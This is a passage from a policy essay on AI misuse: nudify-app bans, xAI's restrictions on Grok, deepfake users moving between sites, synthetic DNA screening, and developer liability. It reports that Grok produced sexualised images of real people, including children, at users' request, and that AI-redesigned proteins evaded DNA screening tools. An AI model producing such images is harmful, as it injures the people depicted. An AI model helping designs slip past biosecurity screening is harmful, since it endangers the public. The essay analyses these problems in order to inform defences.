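The European Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop these apps from spreading (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). Meta could start with its own adverts. It ran at least 11,000 for nudify tools in the first eight months of 2026, many from repeat offenders who were easy to detect (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*). Meta can check an advert before anyone sees it, but a victim learns about the tool only after somebody has used it on her.

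Minnesota passed its own ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick, who thinks people should shun nudify apps, agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad. A law that covers only dedicated nudify apps would miss a general image editor such as Grok, but one that covers every capable editor could restrict lawful pictures.

The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

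| Measure | Who acts | What is left to the victim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Platform, after a request | Finding the images and reporting them to each platform | In force |
| StopNCII | Platform, after registration | Obtaining and registering each image | Operating on participating platforms |
| British offence of creating deepfakes | Police and prosecutors | Reporting the crime | In force |
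| EU ban on nudify tools | Supplier of the tool | Nothing, if suppliers comply | In force, with most leading sites still online |
| Minnesota ban on nudify tools | Supplier of the tool | Nothing, if suppliers comply | Passed, challenged in court by xAI |

### What xAI changed in Grok

Grok shows how much a developer can do while it still controls its model. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website and app. On X, users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. It replied in public with the altered picture, and users did not need tricks to get past its safeguards.

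The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. At that rate, about 190 a minute, Grok would have made another 547,000 in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act gives a platform to remove an image. CCDH extrapolated from a sample and did not assess whether the people pictured had consented, according to Particle News' *estimate puts groks sexualized outputs at 3 million in 11 days*, so the number of non-consensual images is less certain than the total.

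xAI made its changes in stages as governments opened investigations and threatened to suspend the service:

- On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Free users could still make images in the separate Grok app (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026)).
- On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation into X.
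- On 14 January X announced new restrictions on undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported. It blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of that kind only where they were illegal (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*).

AI Forensics measured the effect on X. In a sample of 20,000 images from the last week of December, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%. This is good evidence that something changed, but the second measurement ended on the day xAI announced its block, so the fall may be due more to the paywall and to safeguards xAI had already added.

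The number of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing probably fell even more than their share did. Subscribers had made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and made nearly all of them afterwards. If subscribers made as many images as before, and a tenth of those showed people in minimal clothing, the number of such images would have fallen from 53 to about two for every 100 images Grok had made before the paywall.

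That estimate excludes images made elsewhere. AI Forensics found that users could still sexualise real people with Grok on 20 January, and that Grok's website and app had produced far more explicit material than X. It did not measure whether users had moved to them from X. The European rules that require X to assess its platform's risks did not cover Grok's website and app at the time, so xAI faced less pressure to change them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted.

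The new restrictions also left old images in place. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could open it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Regulators have been slower than xAI. Ofcom published an update on its investigation in October, and the European Commission had not decided its case by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and asks whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of its existing rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, reported that the British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards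 into Grok. Such an order would matter because xAI can reverse a voluntary change whenever the pressure eases.

### Where users went when a major site closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a company withdrew a service the site depended on. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on 4chan and on two other websites, which they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

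They estimated how many deepfake posts each site would have had without the closure and the new law. For each deepfake category, they combined other pornographic categories on the same site into a weighted average that had followed the same trend beforehand, then compared the two from late April to the end of September. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis on the other categories, as though the closure had affected those instead.

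| Category | Extra posts per week | Strength of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | Statistically significant, but the rise began in March |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | Statistically significant |
| Website B, fakes | 17 | Not significant |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | Not significant |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Largest effect among ten boards, but a one-in-ten result by chance, and the site had been offline for 11 days in April |

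Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved to other sites. They have strong evidence that the closure and the law did not suppress deepfakes on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users caused the increase. They did not track individual users across sites, and AI image tools were also improving during those months, which could have increased deepfake posts without affecting the other categories.

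The size of the increase also suggests that displacement was only part of the cause. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, and one post can contain many images, but much of the growth on the other sites was probably new activity.

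The study tested whether the threat of prosecution and the loss of one site discouraged people, and found no sign that either did. Its results don't show that the Take It Down Act has failed, because it ended in September 2025, eight months before the Act required platforms to start removing images on request.

An earlier closure provides more direct evidence that users move to other sites. After Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes, which had launched within a week of the ban. When users move like this, the victims often stay the same. If a woman's former partner posts a fake of her on a different website, the closure has helped her only if fewer people see it there.

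There is less evidence on nudify apps. Removing an app from Apple's or Google's store makes it harder to find, but people can use nudify websites without going through a store. Those sites had 38 million visits in October, so demand remained high. Working out how many of the visitors had previously used an app would require traffic figures from before and after the removals.

Companies that serve many sites could limit this movement better than those that close sites one at a time. Morgan, Farid and Nightingale checked 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 38 sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Cloudflare was the sites' most common hosting provider, Google their most common supplier of advertising and security certificates, and Proton their most common email provider. If all three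 companies refused all 38 sites at once, operators would have to replace several services together, and users would have fewer places to go. Some operators would still find less scrupulous suppliers, and people who run open-weight image models on their own computers need none of these services to make a fake.

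## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can give advice about biology but cannot make DNA. Scientists who need a particular genetic sequence usually order it from a manufacturer. Most customers are studying diseases, developing medicines or improving industrial microbes. Someone who wanted to start an outbreak might also order DNA this way, so the supplier may be able to stop a person whom a model has already helped.

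Like a bank in a transfer scam, a DNA supplier controls something that the offender needs and AI cannot provide. However, the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), an analysis supporting a proposed law, calls access to physical DNA an "increasingly eroding chokepoint" because synthesis keeps getting cheaper.

The people whom screening protects cannot do it themselves. They have no contract with the supplier, pay it nothing, and never learn when it refuses a dangerous order. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI developers have an obvious interest in another industry taking on the duty, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

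### What suppliers check

Suppliers that screen orders make two checks. Software compares the order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine researcher may have good reason to order a sequence that the software flags.

Screening began as voluntary work, with private groups developing software for suppliers in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Companies with more than half of the world's synthesis capacity now belong to an industry association with a common screening procedure. But when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders in 2024 for material that should have raised concern, suppliers filled almost all of them.

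AI has also made screening harder. Screening tools look for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, but AI design tools can produce proteins with different sequences that may work in the same way. Wittmann and co-authors reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening tools. Suppliers shared a fix, but it did not catch every redesigned version.

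A later test was more encouraging. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, examined four tools that their makers had recently updated to detect AI-redesigned proteins. Two exceeded the American screening framework's requirements, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still called for new methods because AI design tools will keep improving.

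One group can develop a better screening tool for every supplier, just as one group can repair shared software for all its users. Developers of biological AI could help too. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept, SynthID Bio, that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could use the mark to identify where a design came from, but only if the designer used a tool that adds it.

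### What screening costs and who pays

The European Commission estimates that its proposed law would require about 100 companies in the EU to screen orders. It assumes that 30 of them already check their customers. Each of the other 70 would spend about €150,000 a year on an extra employee, software and compliance, for a total of €10.5 million. A second estimate, based on the number of orders, is €22.2 million for checking customers. The European market for custom DNA and RNA is worth roughly €500 million, so the two estimates are about 2% and 4% of sales.

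If suppliers raise their prices to cover screening, American taxpayers will bear part of the increase, because federal grants pay for many of the orders. Honest researchers also have to prove who they are and keep records. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new American policy to create a great deal of work for biosafety staff at research institutions.

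Even the higher European estimate is only about five cents a year per EU resident. The Commission puts the benefit at €2.9 billion in 2027, using a model from the research institute RAND. The model assumes a legal duty would lead suppliers to screen 98% of EU orders, which would reduce the risk of deliberate misuse by 35% and of accidents by 86%. The smaller effect on misuse is plausible, because someone determined to cause harm is more likely than an honest laboratory to try to evade screening.

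Nobody can estimate these benefits precisely. The Commission also puts the annual chance of an accident or attack on the scale of a pandemic at 1%, and its cost to the EU at €19.6 trillion. The expected loss is therefore €196 billion a year, and a 35% reduction would be worth about €69 billion, more than 20 times the stated benefit of €2.9 billion. The stated benefit must therefore be based on narrower assumptions about how much risk screening can remove. Even if that figure were 100 times too high, the benefit would still be €29 million, more than either estimate of the suppliers' costs. The case for screening therefore does not depend on a precise forecast, although a full comparison would include the cost to customers.

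### Why a careful supplier can lose business

If the EU's 100 companies shared the market equally, each would have sales of €5 million a year. A company that spent €150,000 on screening would need to charge about 3% more than a rival that spent nothing, and it might deliver more slowly. An honest customer who cares only about price and speed would choose the rival, even though the rival's lack of screening puts other people at risk.

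Cheaper DNA could make this disadvantage worse. Suppose a check costs €1 on a €100 order, or 1% of the price. If automation reduces the cost of the check to €0.20, as one study the Commission cites expects, but the price of the order falls to €10, the check costs 2% of the price.

A misuser has a stronger reason to avoid careful suppliers and needs only one careless supplier. Similarly, someone refused by one AI model may try another. In the table, ten suppliers of equal size serve a market, and the misuser places one order. Suppliers that screen stop 90% of dangerous orders, and the rest stop none.

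| Suppliers that screen | Chance the order succeeds if the misuser chooses at random | Chance if the misuser knows who does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 55% | 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 28% | 100% |
| All 10 | 10% | 10% |

Each additional supplier that screens orders makes the public safer, provided misusers don't know which suppliers screen. If they do know, and eight of ten suppliers screen, they will order from one of the other two, so the public gains nothing until all ten screen. Voluntary screening is therefore weakest against the best-informed misusers. A legal duty on every supplier stops careless suppliers from undercutting the others on price by not screening, and it denies misusers an easy way to avoid screening.

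Hiding which suppliers are careless has an effect similar to that of silent alarms. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. It also calls for enough secrecy that a misuser cannot easily identify a supplier that might let an order through. The table shows why the 80% target depends on that secrecy. However, secrecy also prevents honest customers who want to reward careful suppliers from identifying them.

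Refusing an order may achieve little if the customer can order from another supplier. A duty to report suspicious orders lets the authorities investigate the customer, which protects people whichever supplier the customer tries next.

### The American rule covers buyers with federal money

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy that replaces a 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages and will apply fully from October 2027.

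The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* also applied only to researchers with federal funding, but it relied mainly on suppliers declaring that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the organisations that screen orders. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. These suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

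The penalties fall largely on buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check where their staff buy DNA. Suppliers also have a reason to seek approval, because they would otherwise lose those customers.

The policy does not cover privately funded companies, laboratories and individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen everyone, since running two systems could be inconvenient, but nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, so suppliers that do not screen can still charge less, and people who want to avoid screening can still buy from them. The public list of approved suppliers helps universities comply,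 but it also makes the other suppliers easier to identify while the rule covers only part of the market.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that machines already in use remain a risk, because the policy encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back but does not require it. As with immobilisers in new cars, the rule will protect people better as owners replace old equipment.

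A lack of money may limit enforcement. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts whether the agency will get enough for so much work in so little time, 王 reports. Endy still calls the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. A later president could also revise the policy without Congress.

Congress could close the gap by requiring every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would do this. NTI wants Congress to combine the bipartisan House and Senate bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. Large American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which makes sense because it would also bind the rivals that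 now undercut them.

### Europe's proposal and Britain's plans

The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require suppliers of custom DNA and RNA to verify the identity and legitimacy of customers who order potentially dangerous sequences, regardless of who funds those customers. Companies outside the EU would have the same duty when they sell to European customers. The proposal is broader than the American policy. If European authorities can enforce it against foreign companies, it would also make it harder for suppliers to gain an advantage by moving abroad.

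The screening duty was not yet law in mid-2026. The proposed regulation was still awaiting formal scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, according to *Bridging the gap*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. Parliament agreed a position in November on a companion law about genetically modified microbes, and negotiations on that law start on 7 December, according to Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026). The companion law does not contain the screening duty.

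Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that Britain was planning to tighten controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis to prevent its misuse for biological weapons. A plan gives suppliers notice, but those that do not screen keep their price advantage.

A country with a large market may influence foreign suppliers before governments agree on a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American conditions for market access could lead foreign companies that want American customers to screen their orders. That incentive is weaker for a supplier that sells only at home or to countries without a screening rule.

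### Defences that protect whole populations

Screening synthetic DNA can't stop every outbreak. Gronvall points out that people have other ways to alter DNA, and she wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. These defences help whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. They also help when a buyer refused by one supplier goes to another, because they don't depend on where the dangerous material came from.

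Vaccination and cleaner indoor air work best when many people have them. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average. If these measures reduce transmission by 40%, each person infects 1.2 others and the outbreak keeps growing. If they reduce it by 60%, each infects 0.8 others, and a single case leads to about five cases in total before the chain dies out. People who contributed nothing to these measures are then safer too.

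This spread of benefits is also why individuals spend too little. Suppose better air filters cost a café £1,000 a year. They save the owner £200 in staff sickness, and save £3,000 for customers and the people those customers would have infected. The owner loses £800 by installing them, although everyone together gains £2,200. Customers have little reason to pay for the filters either, since everyone in the café breathes the same air whether or not they paid.

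Preparing for an unknown disease is harder to fund privately. Few people will buy a vaccine for an outbreak that may never happen, so a company that develops one early may have no customers. Laboratories, spare factory capacity and systems that detect new diseases are close to what economists call public goods. People benefit from them without paying, and one person's protection does not reduce anyone else's. As with a repair to shared software, anyone who paid voluntarily would receive only a tiny share of the benefit. Taxation solves this by requiring people to contribute.

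Governments already fund some of this work. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) includes a new approach to biosurveillance, which means looking for signs of disease before an outbreak spreads. In the United States, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats DNA screening as one part of a national defence that also includes monitoring disease, tracing the source of an attack and responding to it. National budgets do not completely solve the funding problem. A country that detects an outbreak early also protects its neighbours, so each government has some reason to spend too little and rely on the others.

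## The arguments over who should pay

Arguments over who should pay for protection against AI misuse tend to rely on one of four claims: that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should do so, that those who create opportunities for crime should pay for the results, that developers should be liable for what their models make possible, and that it is unfair to make victims protect themselves against other people's crimes.

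### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The least-cost avoider is the party for whom the cost of the precaution plus the harm that remains is lowest. This is not always the party with the cheapest precaution, because a cheap precaution may prevent very little harm.

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm stopped | Harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 200 | 200 |
| Developer safeguard, if misusers cannot switch models | 50 | 60% | 80 | 130 |
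| Developer safeguard, if misusers can switch to an open-weight model | 50 | 10% | 180 | 230 |
| Blocking by an intermediary | 60 | 50% | 100 | 160 |
| Hardening by every potential victim | 200 | 80% | 40 | 240 |

Hardening prevents the most harm, but it costs more than the losses it prevents. The developer is the least-cost avoider if misusers have no other model to use. If most of them can switch to another model, the developer's safeguard also costs more than it saves, and the intermediary becomes the least-cost avoider.

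Displacement, which critics usually raise as an objection to locks and alarms, applies just as much to developer safeguards. If a share *s* of misusers switches to another model, the safeguard in the example stops 60% × (1 − *s*) of the harm. The 10% in the table therefore means five in six misusers switch. The safeguard is worth its cost if fewer than 58% switch, and it beats the intermediary only if fewer than 25% do.

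That share will vary from crime to crime. A bored teenager may give up when a chatbot refuses, as many burglars did after one failed attempt, while a ransomware gang will download an open-weight model. The share will also change over time. Suppose a safeguard stops 60% of the harm for six months, then an equally capable open-weight model appears and it stops only 10% for the next six. The total for the year is 180, which is better than doing nothing but worse than the intermediary's 160.

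A rule that binds every developer in one country would stop misusers from switching between those developers, but not from using a foreign model whose weights are already public.

### What the cheapest option leaves out

Safeguards have costs that do not appear in a developer's accounts. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z, a venture capital firm with money at stake because it invests in AI companies, accepts the least-cost avoider principle but warns against applying it bluntly to developers. It argues that a developer trying to bring the risk close to zero would make its model refuse whole categories of requests, including many harmless ones. In the example, if the safeguard also blocked legitimate uses worth 40, its true cost would be 90 and its total 170. The intermediary would then be the better choice even if no misuser switched.

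The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, doubts that AI companies are the least-cost avoiders when someone uses a model to break securities law. It was criticising a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable for such violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A stockbroking firm has its own compliance staff, and even a private investor can get legal advice about one transaction for less than a developer would spend preparing for every possible violation.

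That argument is persuasive for people who want to obey the law. A fraudster could avoid the harm at no cost by not committing fraud, so the misuser is, taken literally, always the least-cost avoider. This is little help to a government that cannot find the fraudster, so the useful comparison is between parties whose behaviour a rule can change.

The party that acts also does not have to be the one that pays. Suppose the intermediary is a bank. The total cost is 160 regardless of whether the bank, its customers, AI developers or taxpayers pay the 60 for blocking, and regardless of who bears the remaining 100 in fraud losses. But a bank that bears none of the losses gains nothing by spending 60. If it has to refund victims, as British banks now do, spending 60 saves it 100, so it has a reason to act. Developers or taxpayers could instead fund the same work with a grant of 60, provided that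 somebody checks that the bank does it.

### Charging those who create the opportunity

Pollution is an externality because people downstream bear the damage. *Crime as pollution* (Farrell and Roman, 2006) extended the idea to crime. An earlier chapter by Roman and Farrell, *Cost-Benefit Analysis for Crime Prevention*, gave the example of carmakers, which for years saved money by leaving out theft protection while the public suffered millions of car crimes. A government could tax or fine companies for creating opportunities for crime, and use the money to compensate victims.

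Suppose a company saves £40 per product by leaving out a security feature, and this leads to crimes that cost other people £100. The company gains £40 and society as a whole loses £60. If the government charges £100 for each product without the feature, the company will fit it. The government does not have to specify the feature, so the company can look for a cheaper one that works equally well.

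As with the carmakers' lawsuits, the argument fits a company that sells insecure software better than it fits an AI developer. But when a criminal uses a model to exploit a flaw in that software, both companies helped create the opportunity.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked where such a chain of responsibility should end. They left open whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel seller and the truck company should all have been liable when Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Splitting the damages equally among the three would not solve the problem. If a precaution costing 50 would prevent harm of 90, a company liable for a third of that harm would save only 30 by taking the precaution, so it would not take it.

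Lynch, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Crime as Pollution?*, rejected the comparison. Scientists can measure whether a chemical exceeds its natural background level, but crime has no natural level because the law defines what counts as crime. Even if a government chose a level, American crime had fallen for so long that it might already be below that level. They also pointed out that much urban pollution comes from scattered sources, such as traffic, which need different controls from those used on a factory chimney.

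The objection about definitions barely weakens the economic argument, which requires an estimate of the harm that a missing precaution caused, not a background level. The objection about scattered sources is more serious for AI, because nobody can count the crimes that people commit with a downloaded model on their own computers the way an official can measure what comes out of a chimney.

Lynch and colleagues' main concern was fairness. They cite research showing that American environmental controls have worked less well for poor and minority neighbourhoods, and they expect market-based crime controls to repeat the pattern. They did not test this on crime, but it is plausible, since a company that can choose between paying a charge and improving its product may improve the expensive version and pay the charge on the cheap one.

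### What negligence law already requires of developers

A person who sues for negligence in the United States has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused an injury. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of liability for injuries that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

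Liability may extend to deliberate misuse. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung imagined a company that releases a model without testing how people could misuse it or adding effective safeguards. A criminal then uses it to write a computer worm he could not otherwise have written, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. They thought the company could plausibly be liable. Courts often excuse a defendant when a third party's crime was unforeseeable, but AI companies have warned publicly about this kind of misuse, so they may struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen it. Some courts might still refuse to hear such claims, as some have with claims against gun manufacturers.

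Negligence law also protects people much better against injury and property damage than against purely financial or emotional harm, which it imposes a duty to avoid only in narrow circumstances. A patient injured when an attack disables a hospital would have a much stronger claim than a pensioner who sends her savings to a scammer or a schoolgirl whose classmate makes a sexual deepfake of her. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty to cases where a model behaves like a wrongdoer, for instance when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. That would not obviously help the pensioner if a human scammer committed the fraud and the model only wrote his messages.

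Some lawyers prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability law includes some strict liability rules, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that even if it is, those rules apply only to products sold or distributed commercially. They would not cover a stolen model or many free releases of model weights.

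### Making the developer pay what the misuser cannot

Hay and Spier used a mathematical model to work out when a manufacturer should pay for harm that its customers do to others. If customers can afford to pay for the damage they cause, they alone should be liable. They will then be careful and pay extra for safe products, which manufacturers will supply. But if customers have little money, they have less to lose, so they take too little care and buy products that are too dangerous.

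For that case, Hay and Spier proposed "residual-manufacturer liability". If an injury costs *d* and the customer has only *w*, the two pay:

Customer = the smaller of *d* and *w*

Manufacturer = *d* − the customer's payment

If a misuser with £5,000 causes £100,000 of damage, the manufacturer pays £95,000. To see why this can work, let *x* be the manufacturer's spending on safety for each unit, *y* the customer's spending on care, and *π* the chance that the unit injures someone. Under competition, the manufacturer adds its expected payments to the price. Leaving aside other production costs, each unit therefore costs the customer:

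*x* + *y* + *πd*

This sum is also the unit's cost to society. A manufacturer must keep it low to attract customers, so it spends the right amount on safety. Customers are still somewhat careless, because none of them can lose more than *w*.

Manufacturer liability can backfire when customers differ. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one values it at $310.01 and will cause $300 of harm that he cannot pay for. Without manufacturer liability, the price is $10 and everybody buys. With it, the manufacturer must cover an average of $3 in damages per unit, so the price rises to $13 and the 99 harmless customers stop buying. The price then rises to $310, which the harmful customer still pays. The victim is compensated, but liability has prevented no harm and has deprived the harmless customers of the product.

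AI could produce the same result, because a criminal who expects to make hundreds of dollars from each attack will hardly notice a higher subscription price, while a student might cancel. But Hay and Spier assume that the manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart or control what they do after the sale. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban users and check the identity of anyone who wants its most dangerous features, so it can reduce its liability without charging the student more. An open-weight developer can do none of this, and if it gives the model away it has no price to raise, so its only sure way to avoid the liability is not to release the weights.

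a16z proposes nearly the opposite rule. Courts would presume that the user is liable for what he asks a model to produce, unless the developer was clearly at fault, for example by designing a product for wrongdoing. Each defendant would pay only its own share. If a court found a penniless misuser 80% at fault for a £100,000 loss and the developer 20%, the victim would receive £20,000 and bear the other £80,000. a16z argues that start-ups could not survive larger judgments, which would leave the market to a few rich companies. That is a real cost, but under its rule victims would pay to avoid it.

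### Useful features that liability could remove

Developers receive only part of the value their models create. Suppose a feature is worth 100 to its users, who pay the developer 10 for it, and other people misuse it to cause harm of 20. Society gains 80. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm and lose 10, so it would withdraw the feature. Under negligence, it could keep the feature without paying for the harm, provided a court agreed that offering it was reasonable.

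Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for that theft just because the lessons were good. Models that find software flaws raise the same difficulty, since defenders need these models too.

Supporters of strict liability answer that governments can subsidise useful AI separately. But a general subsidy would not save the feature in the example, because the developer could take the money and still withdraw the feature. The government would have to subsidise that particular feature, and thousands of others. Ramakrishnan thinks a legislature is unlikely to create such a scheme and would not find it easy to run.

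### Proving that the model caused the harm

Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Van der Merwe and colleagues considered this one of the main limits on suing developers. Even a victim who identifies the model has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. If the developer skipped a safety test, for instance, the victim has to show that the test would have led the developer to fix the problem or hold back the model.

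Open-weight models make it harder to win lawsuits against the makers of closed models over missing safeguards. In van der Merwe and colleagues' example, the criminal could not have written the worm without the company's model. But if he could have downloaded an equally good model for free, the company can argue that its carelessness made no difference. Safeguards on closed models are also less useful when people can easily switch to an open one.

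Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. When people injured by the drug DES could not identify its manufacturer, some courts let them recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. A judge could in principle treat AI developers the same way. But market share is hard to calculate for models that people download for free, and a model that few people use may still be popular with criminals.

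The need for proof can also encourage risky choices. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of users' requests, and a victim's lawyers can demand them. A company that publishes the weights has no such records. Ramakrishnan points out that open release, although riskier, may therefore be safer for the company in court. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a court can treat the decision to release the weights as careless. Under strict liability, choosing the more careful form of release helps the company in court only if it prevents some of the harm.

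### A reason not to look for risks

A developer that tests its model for dangerous abilities creates documents that could later show it knew about those abilities. If someone then misuses the model, the victim can use the documents to help prove carelessness, and a court may award punitive damages because of them. A company that never tested has fewer such documents to hand over, although a court might consider the failure to test careless in itself.

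In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislators could require companies to investigate risks, treat those investigations as evidence of care, or use strict liability for some risks. Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since argued that strict liability would probably make matters worse, because victims would still have to prove causation and evidence that a model can cause harm would become even more costly to the company that found it. He now wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anything goes wrong. a16z wants legal protection for developers that report failures. This is in its interest, but it would address the same problem.

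### Losses larger than the company

Liability cannot take more from a company than it owns. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose between safety programmes of different strength. The table gives the total cost of each programme to the company and to society under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
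|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but a company that cares only about money chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better because a careful company can escape liability. His figures only partly support this. If courts regarded the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would adopt it, since spending $50 million is cheaper than an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would still choose the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Getting the safest option would take a regulator that could require it in advance, or a company that cared about more than its expected losses.

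In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the rest of the industry should cover whatever the responsible company cannot. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, based on measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which they contribute to funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

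In the example, other AI companies would provide the missing $195 billion. Victims would be much better off, but the responsible company would still lose at most $5 billion, so its financial incentive to prevent harm would not change. Friedman relies on rivals to change the company's behaviour, because they would have a strong reason to monitor it and share safety tools. He answers the worry about moral hazard by having the fund pay only after the responsible company has spent all its own money.

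Friedman's plan would work only if rival developers had some power to inspect one another. A developer in a country outside the scheme could also cause a disaster without having contributed to it. The damage from a disaster could exceed the industry's wealth. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The plan covers catastrophes, so it would not help victims of ordinary scams or deepfakes.

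### Levies and compulsory insurance

A levy on developers does not require anyone to prove which model a criminal used. It could pay for protection as well as compensation. In the opening example, developers could fund the intermediary's 60 and so help reduce harm from models they do not control.

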